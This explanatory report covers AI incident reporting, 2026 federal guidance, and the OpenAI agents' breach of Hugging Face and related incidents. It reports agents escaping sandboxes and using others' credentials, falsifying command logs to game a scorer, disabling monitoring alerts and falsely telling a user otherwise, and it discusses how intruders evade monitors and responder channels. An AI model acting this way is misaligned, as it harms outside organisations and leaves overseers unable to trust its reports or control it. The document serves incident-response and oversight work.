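# Out-of-band channels, escalation triggers and report contents for AI incidents

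## What AI incident reporting is and who takes part

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling the right people that an AI system has gone wrong, with usable facts and in time for them to act. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits its operator set. Examples include a chatbot that helps someone plan a poisoning and a program that escapes its test environment, even if it does no damage. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. Laws cover narrower classes of incident. Companies must report a *serious incident* under the EU AI Act and a *critical safety incident* under SB 53, California's law on developers of the most capable models.

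Aviation and nuclear power worked on incident reporting long before AI developers did. Three US federal agencies published joint guidance for AI developers on 16 October 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all said that summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

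### One report, from the first alert to the public

Suppose a developer is testing an agent overnight. An agent is an AI system that can act on its own towards a goal, for instance by running programs or sending messages. This agent's task is to hack a practice server, and it should stay inside a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the rest of the network. At 02:10 it finds a gap in the sandbox and logs in to the real server of a small bookkeeping firm.

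The first alert probably comes from another AI system. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson, who reports this testimony, adds that the federal agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. An engineer or the bookkeeper might also spot the login. The bookkeeping firm is an *affected party*, a person or organisation outside the developer whose systems, data or safety the incident affected. It can alert the developer only if it can find someone there to contact.

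Inside the company, the alert goes to the on-call lead, the employee on duty that night. She confirms that it is real and assigns it a *severity level*, which determines who is told and how quickly. She also has a list of *escalation triggers*, conditions set in advance that require her to pass an event to a higher level or to an outside body. An agent logging in to a stranger's server would be an obvious trigger. With the list, she doesn't have to decide at 2:30 a.m. whether to wake an executive.

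Her first instinct may be to post in the company chat. That is an *in-band channel*, a communication route that depends on the systems that may be compromised. An *out-of-band channel* shares none of those systems, accounts or devices, so it still works if they are compromised. At 02:30 she doesn't yet know how far the agent got, so she has good reason to start with an out-of-band channel.

Published guidance is vague about who should receive the first report of an AI incident. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a response led by the developer's technical, legal and security teams, with outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors as needed, but it doesn't say who takes the first call. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) addresses its advice on incident response to chief AI officers,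 chief information security officers, other senior managers and specialised response units. These are sensible lists of who should join the response in its first hours, but a company that follows them still has to appoint someone to receive the initial report.

Executives take part mainly in deciding whether to restart a run. Stopping a run can be quick and even automatic, but restarting is slower because the federal agencies want senior leadership to be satisfied with the risk first.

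The company then informs people outside it. The bookkeeping firm needs to know soonest, because its server may still be open. Regulators may be legally entitled to a report, and many of their deadlines run from *awareness*, the point at which an organisation counts as knowing of an incident. In the example, that could be when the alert arrives at 02:10, when the lead reads it, or when she concludes that it is real, and the deadline depends on which one counts. She can report little in the first hours, so reports on one incident usually come in a series. An *initial report* gives what the company knows at the start, *follow-up reports* add what it has since learned, and a *final report* completes the account. The company tells the public last, often in a blog post.

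### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its May 2026 brief, it complains that people use three terms interchangeably even though the terms refer to different activities.

*Incident response* is the work of containing an incident, limiting its damage and recovering from it. It happens in real time and under uncertainty, as when the on-call lead stops the run. *Incident reporting* means formally notifying a designated government body that a qualifying event has occurred. Information goes one way, from company to authority, usually because a law or an agreement requires it, though companies can also report voluntarily. *Information sharing* is an ongoing exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. No specific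 event has to trigger it. Participants share in anticipation of trouble, and they stop if they expect sharing to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive edge.

Under these definitions, the call to the bookkeeping firm is not reporting, because the firm is not an authority. The Frontier Model Forum counts affected parties among the actors in incident response, while the federal agencies put the call under "Report". If someone writes a plan from both documents without deciding early which usage to follow, the call may be assigned to no one.

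The Forum has practical reasons for separating voluntary sharing from mandatory reporting. Near-misses, anomalies and false alarms can matter for safety without meriting a formal report, and the Forum would send them through voluntary sharing. Companies would disclose less in a sharing forum if taking part could itself trigger a legal duty to report. If the legal definition of an incident were too broad, authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. Companies would each interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody could compare the results. The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis, because they lead to inaccurate early reports, and it points out that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

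The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so narrow definitions and longer deadlines suit them. The concern about an overwhelming number of reports is still fair, but the argument about deadlines is weaker than it seems. A series of reports mostly addresses it, because the initial report can be due quickly if nobody expects it to explain the cause.

The Forum keeps its own information sharing narrow. Since March 2025, its members have had a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information: exploitable flaws in models, threats from people who want to access or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, including model autonomy. An agent that nearly escaped its sandbox would fit the third category, though that category seems designed more for capabilities than for events.

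### The Key Practices of October 2026

The federal guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), together with the National Security Agency's (NSA) Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order directs the executive branch to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", ExecutiveGov reports. It covers highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, whether or not they have been shown to be superhuman.

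The ten practices fall into five stages, and all are voluntary. The details in the table come from the agencies' text and a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Some of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access for agents; a strict list of permitted network destinations; a fast way to stop an agent |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Severity scoring, drills, inbound reporting channels, external auditors |
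| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network; "canaries" that reveal an escaped agent |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keeping agents away from monitors and logs; testing the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserving logs and model weights; human checks of key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected runs automatically; pausing similar agents; revoking credentials |
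| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuilding from verified copies; checking that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notice, timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Legal reports first, then voluntary ones |
| Report | 10. The public | Disclosure of details where appropriate |

The guidance centers on the *control incident* (in full, "SI control incident"), in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident counts whether or not anyone outside the company notices an effect. An *SI control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

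That definition depends heavily on what counts as "significant". The agencies list incident severity scores among the areas for future work, and for now each organisation sets its own criteria under Practice 2.1. Two developers could therefore see the same agent behaviour and log it differently, which is the kind of inconsistency the Forum had warned of five months earlier.

### Target or source

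NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident is roughly an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security rules. The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by whether the AI system is the source or the target. If a thief breaks into the developer's network and copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, this is a cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the target. If the agent under test breaks into the bookkeeping firm, this is a control incident because the AI system is the source. It is also a cybersecurity incident because the firm's server is the target, so the same events can call for two kinds of report.

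Plenty of control incidents would have no cybersecurity side. The agencies mention agents that move machinery without authorisation, contact outsiders or make payments.

NIST had tried a similar division in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated attacks on AI, with the AI "as the object", from misuse and malfunction, with the AI "as the subject". Its working definition of misuse and malfunction required harm. The October definition does not, which seems better for agents, since a harmless escape and a ruinous one can exploit the same weakness. The split may also shape SP 800-61, NIST's standard guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

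"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent copies the files because it read a web page on which an attacker had hidden the text "log in to this server and copy the files". This attack is called prompt injection, and the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. The firm has lost the same files to the same agent, but the event is no longer primarily a control incident. The agencies also treat actions as instructed when they result from a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in the model. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot.

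There are decent reasons to treat prompt-injected agents separately from agents that leave their instructions unprompted. An injected agent has an attacker behind it, and cybersecurity has procedures for attackers; Raunak and Cihon give prompt injection as their first example of an attack on AI. Counting the two together would also distort statistics on how often agents leave their instructions unprompted.

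But the defence works only if someone knows the cause. At 02:10 the on-call lead sees a login, and she may need days to find out whether a hidden instruction caused it. A company with separate procedures for the two cases would have to finish its investigation before it knew which procedure to start. The agencies also invite voluntary reports about control incidents and near-misses, so a developer could follow the guidance exactly and never tell CAISSI about an injected agent. The sensible arrangement is probably a single intake for everything an agent does outside its limits, with the label added later.

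### Whom to tell

Practices 8 to 10 come last in the list, but the agencies want organisations to consult all ten throughout an incident, so the bookkeeper should not have to wait for the "Recover" stage.

Under Practice 8, the developer notifies every party whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it used only to reach others. If the agent reached the bookkeeping firm through a hosting company's machine, the developer notifies the hosting company too. The National Law Review adds that developers should give the affected parties' responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the evaluation and infrastructure firms involved. The transcripts may be the quickest way for victims to find out what to repair.

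Practice 9 covers two different acts, which the Forum's vocabulary helps to distinguish. A developer first meets its legal duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement where required. It then voluntarily gives CAISSI and SISC AI-specific facts about incidents and near-misses. The voluntary account should focus on what the agent did without authorization and why, since a conventional breach report would mostly describe which systems were compromised.

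The summaries of Practice 10 differ, though both leave room for a company to stay quiet. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes it as sharing details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The National Law Review describes it more narrowly, as disclosure when and where required.

This scheme notifies affected parties but gives them little guidance. The TechRadar piece points out that the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and that none of the outside organisations hit in 2026 were doing so at the time. Under Practice 6.4, for example, the developer revokes the credentials it controls, but the bookkeeping firm has to find and cancel any tokens or permissions the agent picked up inside the firm's systems. The piece advises companies to write notification terms into their contracts with agent vendors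 and to make sure that a developer can find the right contact. Contracts will not help a firm that, like the bookkeeping firm in the example, has never dealt with the developer.

These practices are voluntary but may not stay so in effect, because the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A developer that treats them as a complete checklist could still overlook how its own staff communicate during an incident. Practice 1 restricts unauthorised communication between agents, and Practice 2.3 calls for inbound channels through which outsiders can report. Practices 1.1 to 2.3 contain no recommendation that responders set up an out-of-band channel, and neither the National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA lists such a recommendation among the later practices.

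## How AI incidents in 2026 were noticed, escalated and disclosed

Several real organisations had incidents like the bookkeeping firm's in 2026. The best documented happened at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents were its own. Both companies later published detailed timelines, which readers can use to check who noticed what, and when.

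Five dates matter in any AI incident: when it occurred, when somebody first saw a sign of it, when somebody responsible understood that sign, when the affected parties were told, and when the public found out. At OpenAI, most of the delay was between seeing the signs and understanding them.

### Early signs at OpenAI in May and June

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the incident to training runs on ordinary tasks such as filling in spreadsheets. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, many without internet access, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate. But they shared a package server, an internal service for downloading software. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and they came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had exploited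 a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this almost immediately. Around 26 May it saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. But the leaders who handled the July incident about 40 days later did not know about the board, as OpenAI acknowledges in its accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

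Also on 26 May, agents wrote files to Hugging Face's platform using login credentials that its users had left exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July attack, but it was still unauthorised use of other people's accounts on another company's service. The first contact with Hugging Face that OpenAI describes was on 17 July, about a different matter.

The clearest missed chance came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, though the responders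 may not have known that.

The advice is easier to understand because ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. Even so, these responders had identified the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the leaders of the next response didn't know about it. The 27 June alert is also easy to miss in OpenAI's account. The body of the technical report describes it, but the report's table of key events and the blog post's timeline omit it.

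### The security incident of 5 July

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the package server offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

Accounts differ on whether this happened on 4 or 5 July, mostly because some treat the outage and the response as one event. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts both under 4 July. OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) separate them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of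 Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts.

OpenAI's work was quick and competent as a response to a hacked server. On 6 July it told JFrog, which develops the server software, about the flaw. OpenAI also rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential that agents had abused and blocked the vulnerable routes. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

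The leaders of the response had diagnosed a compromised server but had not realized that agents in supposedly separate runs were teaching one another how to break out. The rebuild cleared the agents' message board only as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new board by 16:01.

### The attack and Hugging Face's response

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main new board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed, and it shared them with the other agents. Early on 11 July, agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across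 several groups of machines.

According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze of the timeline that Hugging Face released on 27 July, several layers of Hugging Face's security tooling raised signals during the attack. Nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face eventually caught the intrusion with an AI-assisted system that sorts security data. The company cut off access on 13 July, and the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC.

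The busiest days, 11 and 12 July, were a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) includes better alerting among its fixes, so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests that paging had not worked so well that weekend.

By 13 July the attack had already weakened considerably. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. This was almost certainly not a deliberate response, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

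Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. By then the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It believed that an autonomous AI system was responsible but didn't know whose, and it was still checking whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion, released with the later timeline, that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. The only customer records they read concerned search queries.

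During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

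### How OpenAI discovered its part

OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure. It asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server, an alert that led to the discovery of what had happened. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI cloud store and took control of the machine hosting the package server. At first, nobody connected any of this with Hugging Face.

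On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

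Each company therefore held part of the answer. If the two security teams had compared evidence on 17 July, they might have found the connection three days earlier and perhaps spared OpenAI some of the damage of 19 July. But OpenAI had called as a customer to ask about its data, so it had no particular reason to compare server names.

OpenAI told Hugging Face of its conclusion on 20 July and the public on 21 July, five days after the original disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For those five days, a police complaint stood against an unidentified attacker. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. If he is right, quick attribution can matter well beyond the two companies.

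OpenAI also corrected its first public account of the attack. On 21 July it attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described as pre-release and even more capable. By 26 August OpenAI was saying that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype, similar in scale to Sol, that it had never intended to release. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but they then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

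### The explanations of 26 August

OpenAI and METR published separate reports on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and both concluded that impossible test questions were a major cause. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat and used the board to pool what they found.

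The reports differ somewhat on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were searching for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the expected answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had inferred from a published paper that it would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

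The transcripts contain reasoning in which agents identified the attack as outside their task, and probably unauthorised, before joining in. Early press coverage was more favourable to the agents. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. The transcripts matter to responders because they show that an agent's recognition that an action is out of bounds can be visible in its recorded reasoning before it acts.

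OpenAI explains its slow response by saying that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. It also says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

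OpenAI's explanation fits 5 July quite well, when a server outage looked like a server problem, but it fits 27 June less well. Without needing a new category, responders that day saw that agents had built a message board and were using a shared server to move around the network, and they let the run continue.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read the agents' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI is testing the monitor on an incident whose details it already knows. An earlier warning also would not have been enough by itself, since the alert of 27 June came 14 days before the breach. I think the more important change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't conclusively dismiss an alert within 30 minutes.

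OpenAI set the scope of the METR investigation, which excluded the company's own response, so the only account of who knew what in June and July is OpenAI's. No outsider has confirmed it. The account is more credible because it is fairly damaging to the company, but it includes little about how the staff involved made their decisions.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI treated another episode, which involved a wiki, as a research finding rather than a security incident. The label matters because a security incident has an owner, a severity level and people waiting for updates, while a research finding can wait until somebody writes it up. If an agent has acted on a system that other people use, they still have an interest in hearing about it, even if the event is called research.

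On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the first breach. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which it had disclosed by 9 September. A company that announces the results of a search for past incidents should probably expect to revise the count, and say so.

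In October, Anthropic disclosed two problems, one involving visa forms and the other a false tip to the police. Monitoring designed to catch intrusions might miss both, because a model can submit a form or send a tip without breaking into anything. The people affected may be applicants, officials or people wrongly accused, who have no security team for the developer to call.

Google also reported a case that summer, involving its Gemini model. Meta had one too, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

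The longest gap between an incident and its notification, among cases with firm dates for both, was 84 days. A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached on 18 June, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September. Those dates do not show whether the developer discovered the breach only in September or knew in June and delayed notification, which would be much worse. This is a good reason to ask for the date of discovery in any incident report, whether or not the law requires it.

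### Evidence about compromised communication channels

Only the Hugging Face case has direct evidence of this kind. According to OpenAI, agents had a working user credential for Hugging Face's company messaging platform by 21:06 UTC on 11 July. By 16:28 the next day, they had every type of credential the platform uses. They also had keys to the company's private network. The technical report lists the messaging platform among the services agents accessed, but does not describe them reading responders' conversations or impersonating an employee.

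That is enough to justify caution, because an employee who warned a colleague about the intrusion over company chat on 12 July would have been using a system the intruder had keys to. Hugging Face's disclosure four days later mentioned stolen credentials for "our services" but did not specifically mention chat.

On OpenAI's side, agents obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool on 19 July, 2 hours and 40 minutes after it had raised the alert. Agents also learned to falsify the record of which commands they ran. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these entries appeared to be small tests intended to help fool the scorer. Responders therefore had some reason to doubt both what they were reading and the systems they might use to discuss it.

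OpenAI's long delay, however, occurred because knowledge of the message board didn't reach the leaders who needed it, not because channels were compromised. The internal team in May and the on-call staff in June knew about the board, and there is no sign that agents interfered with anything those people wrote. An out-of-band channel would not have fixed this problem. The available details of the Medicare, Anthropic and Google cases don't show whether one would have helped there.

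### Where the time went

The delays fall into four kinds. In a failure to *detect*, nobody sees the event. In a failure to *recognise*, somebody sees a sign of the event but does not understand what it is. In a failure to *classify*, somebody understands the facts but gives them the wrong label or too low a severity level. In a failure to *notify*, somebody knows about the event, but the people who need to know don't hear about it.

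OpenAI had some of each, but it notified outsiders quickly once it understood what it had found. It told JFrog about the server flaw within a day and Hugging Face about the agents on the day it made the connection. Its worst notification failure was internal. Better monitoring would help with detection, but preventing delays like those that began in May and June would require clearer rules about what staff must pass on and when they must stop a run.

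| Case | Interval | Length | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First agent message (12 May) to an internal team observing the board (about 26 May) | About 14 days | Detect |
| OpenAI | That observation to the response led by people unaware of the board (5 July) | About 40 days | Notify, internally |
| OpenAI | Alert of 27 June to stopping the ExploitGym runs (19 July) | 22 days | Classify |
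| OpenAI | Opening the server incident (5 July) to telling JFrog (6 July) | 1 day | None |
| Hugging Face | First theft of production secrets (11 July) to the agents' last action (13 July) | About 2½ days | Detect |
| Hugging Face | End of the attack (13 July) to public disclosure (16 July) | 3 days | None evident |
| OpenAI | First theft of Hugging Face's secrets (11 July) to connecting it with OpenAI's agents (20 July) | 9 days | Detect, then recognise |
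| OpenAI | Making the connection (20 July) to public disclosure (21 July) | 1 day | None |
| Anthropic | Earliest of three breaches (April) to public disclosure (30 July) | At least 91 days | Unclear without the date of discovery |
| Medicare portal | Breach (18 June) to notice to the government (10 September) | 84 days | Unclear without the date of discovery |

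## Why ordinary communication channels can fail during an AI incident

According to the published evidence, OpenAI's staff email and chat were working normally during most of the time it lost in May and June 2026. In several earlier break-ins, however, human criminals had taken over email and chat along with other systems. Those cases are the main reason to keep an out-of-band channel, and they are better documented than any involving AI agents.

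Ordinary channels can fail in four ways. An intruder can read the responders' messages. An intruder can also alter those messages or forge new ones. The channel can go down, sometimes because the responders switch off a system it needs. Finally, someone inside the organisation can stop a report from going further.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, in a passage reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives the basic argument for a separate channel. An out-of-band channel doesn't share the in-band channel's weaknesses, so it isn't affected when in-band messages are read without authorization (a loss of confidentiality) or forged (a loss of integrity), or when the in-band channel goes down (a loss of availability). This holds only if the two channels really are separate. A separate channel also doesn't help when a manager stops a report, since a manager can ignore a phone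 call as easily as an email.

### Intruders who read the responders' messages

Many companies use *single sign-on*, in which one login opens all of an employee's work services. An intruder who takes over that login gets the employee's chat, email and calendar, and the calendar may contain the link to the incident call.

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that targets large companies and their IT help desks. FBI and CISA's advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated in July 2025) reports that the group's members often search a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for discussion of their intrusion. They also frequently join the calls on which responders plan the clean-up, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them and to prepare new ways in.

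Microsoft (2022) described the same habit in LAPSUS$, a group that stole data and often extorted its victims. After copying the data, LAPSUS$ often deleted the victim's systems, which triggered the victim's crisis process. Its members then joined the crisis calls and discussion boards. Microsoft thinks this let them learn how much the victim knew and the victim's state of mind, and make their demands there.

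An intruder who can read the responders' messages knows which stolen accounts they have found and which they have missed. If the incident lead writes that she will revoke six credentials at 04:00, the intruder can switch to a seventh before then. The responders will see their measures fail and may not work out why.

### Altered and forged messages

Microsoft reports that when LAPSUS$ gained control of a victim's cloud services, it created an administrator account and set a rule that sent all the organisation's incoming and outgoing mail to that account. An intruder with that much control over a mail system could presumably also withhold or alter messages, though Microsoft does not report that LAPSUS$ did so.

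Scattered Spider has sometimes joined incident calls by creating user accounts inside the victim's systems, backed by fake social media profiles to make the employees look real. In earlier attacks it also added its own identity provider, a service that verifies users' identities, to the victim's single sign-on. It could then sign in as any employee, even after the victim had changed the passwords.

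An intruder who poses as a colleague on a call could also give instructions as that colleague, such as telling responders to stand down. This is an inference from documented impersonation, since neither Microsoft nor the FBI and CISA describe an intruder giving such orders.

Once responders suspect forgery, they have to check every instruction twice, which slows the response even if every message is genuine. False reassurance probably does the most damage. If someone falsely posts "credentials revoked", nobody goes back to check. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and the defences against them. Its entry for industrial control systems, *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019), recommends using a second channel to confirm that data from the first is intact.

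### Channels that go down

LAPSUS$ created its own administrator account and then removed all the others, locking the victim out of its cloud services. Scattered Spider has encrypted the servers that run victims' virtual machines, which would also take down any chat or ticketing system hosted there. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), the version of the MITRE entry for ordinary company networks, therefore recommends a separate channel as a defense against attackers who stop services as well as those who collect email or chat.

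Responders also cause outages, usually for good reasons. OpenAI took its package server offline on 5 July, and on 20 July it cut off outbound network access for every workload in the affected research environment. Those systems served agents rather than staff conversations, but a company that took a compromised sign-on system offline could log everyone out of chat, including the responders.

An outage cuts responders off from one another and from their documents, which may include the list of whom to call. The prospect of an outage can also delay containment. A lead who knows that shutting off single sign-on will end the incident call has a reason to wait, which gives the intruder more time.

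### Reports that someone stops

An incident can go undisclosed even when no one intends to hide it. *OpenAI's Undisclosed AI Agent Wiki Hijacking* (2026), a blog post by the security company Security Arsenal, reports that OpenAI's agents made roughly 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki. OpenAI did not disclose this because it classed it as misalignment, meaning that the model had acted against its developer's intentions. Reuters later found that OpenAI's agents had used ten other websites in a similar way, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

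An employee may also hold back a report if she thinks the company is reading her messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites one unnamed source who claims that OpenAI's security team uses a version of ChatGPT that can search staff Slack and email to find employees who leak to the press. Even if the tool is used only to find press leaks, an employee who wants to report an incident above her manager might reasonably avoid doing it on Slack.

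Bribery could also make a reporting channel fail. The hacking group LAPSUS$ advertised for employees and suppliers who would sell their logins and approve its sign-in requests. Microsoft documents payment only for access, but someone who has sold access has a motive to suppress any report about it.

In all these cases, who receives the report matters more than the technology used to send it. An encrypted phone line doesn't help if it leads to the manager who dismissed the first report, so at least one channel has to reach someone else.

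### When the suspect is an AI agent

A human intruder usually has to steal or buy an account, but an AI agent the company uses may already have one, so it could read a discussion about itself without breaking into anything. Depending on its job, it may also be able to open tickets and change code.

AI agents can have access to alerting and monitoring systems during ordinary work. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an OpenAI agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of Slack history, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In another case, which OpenAI found on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed the program's connection to a monitoring system, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI says it has no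 satisfying explanation yet.

These two cases are the closest known examples of an AI agent stopping a report. Nothing published suggests that either agent had an incident to hide, and OpenAI suspects a harmless kind of over-persistence. But the security team would still miss an alert, whatever the reason it was stopped.

AI systems also filter what people see. Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts for past incidents because the transcripts were so numerous and it wanted to disclose quickly. ITPro reports that the search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January, and that Anthropic found them only in August while assembling material for METR. This looks like an ordinary mistake, but it would be harder to rule out something worse if the model searching the transcripts or drafting the incident report belonged to the same family as the suspect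 model. Related models may share blind spots, and a suspect agent might leave text that misleads the model reading it.

That last worry is mostly inference, but the federal agencies plan for it. The National Law Review notes that they want humans to verify key facts and models from outside the suspect model's family to cross-check them. They also advise assuming that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. The TechRadar piece treats the log kept by the system the agent touched as evidence, and the agent's account of itself as only a claim.

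Many copies of an agent could perhaps follow every channel in a company at once, which a criminal gang would struggle to do, but no agents have been caught trying. Agents can also use what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents found key material left by earlier agents, which ran a different model, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Stopping the earlier group had not removed this material. OpenAI's clean-up the next day included removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk.

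No AI agent is publicly known to have intercepted or altered messages between people responding to an incident it caused. The closest case is the July agents' access to Hugging Face's messaging platform, though OpenAI doesn't say whether they read anything about the response. The agents also tampered with their own transcripts, which affected the evidence responders examined but not the messages responders sent one another.

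Agents have had the necessary access, and they have interfered with alerts and records. The idea that they would use this access against responders is based on how human criminals behaved, and those criminals had a clear motive to watch. The July agents had a different aim. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they worked together on several projects meant to trick an automated scorer. An agent trying to finish a task might benefit from knowing when somebody plans to stop it, but this is still a hypothesis.

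### One set of accounts for everything

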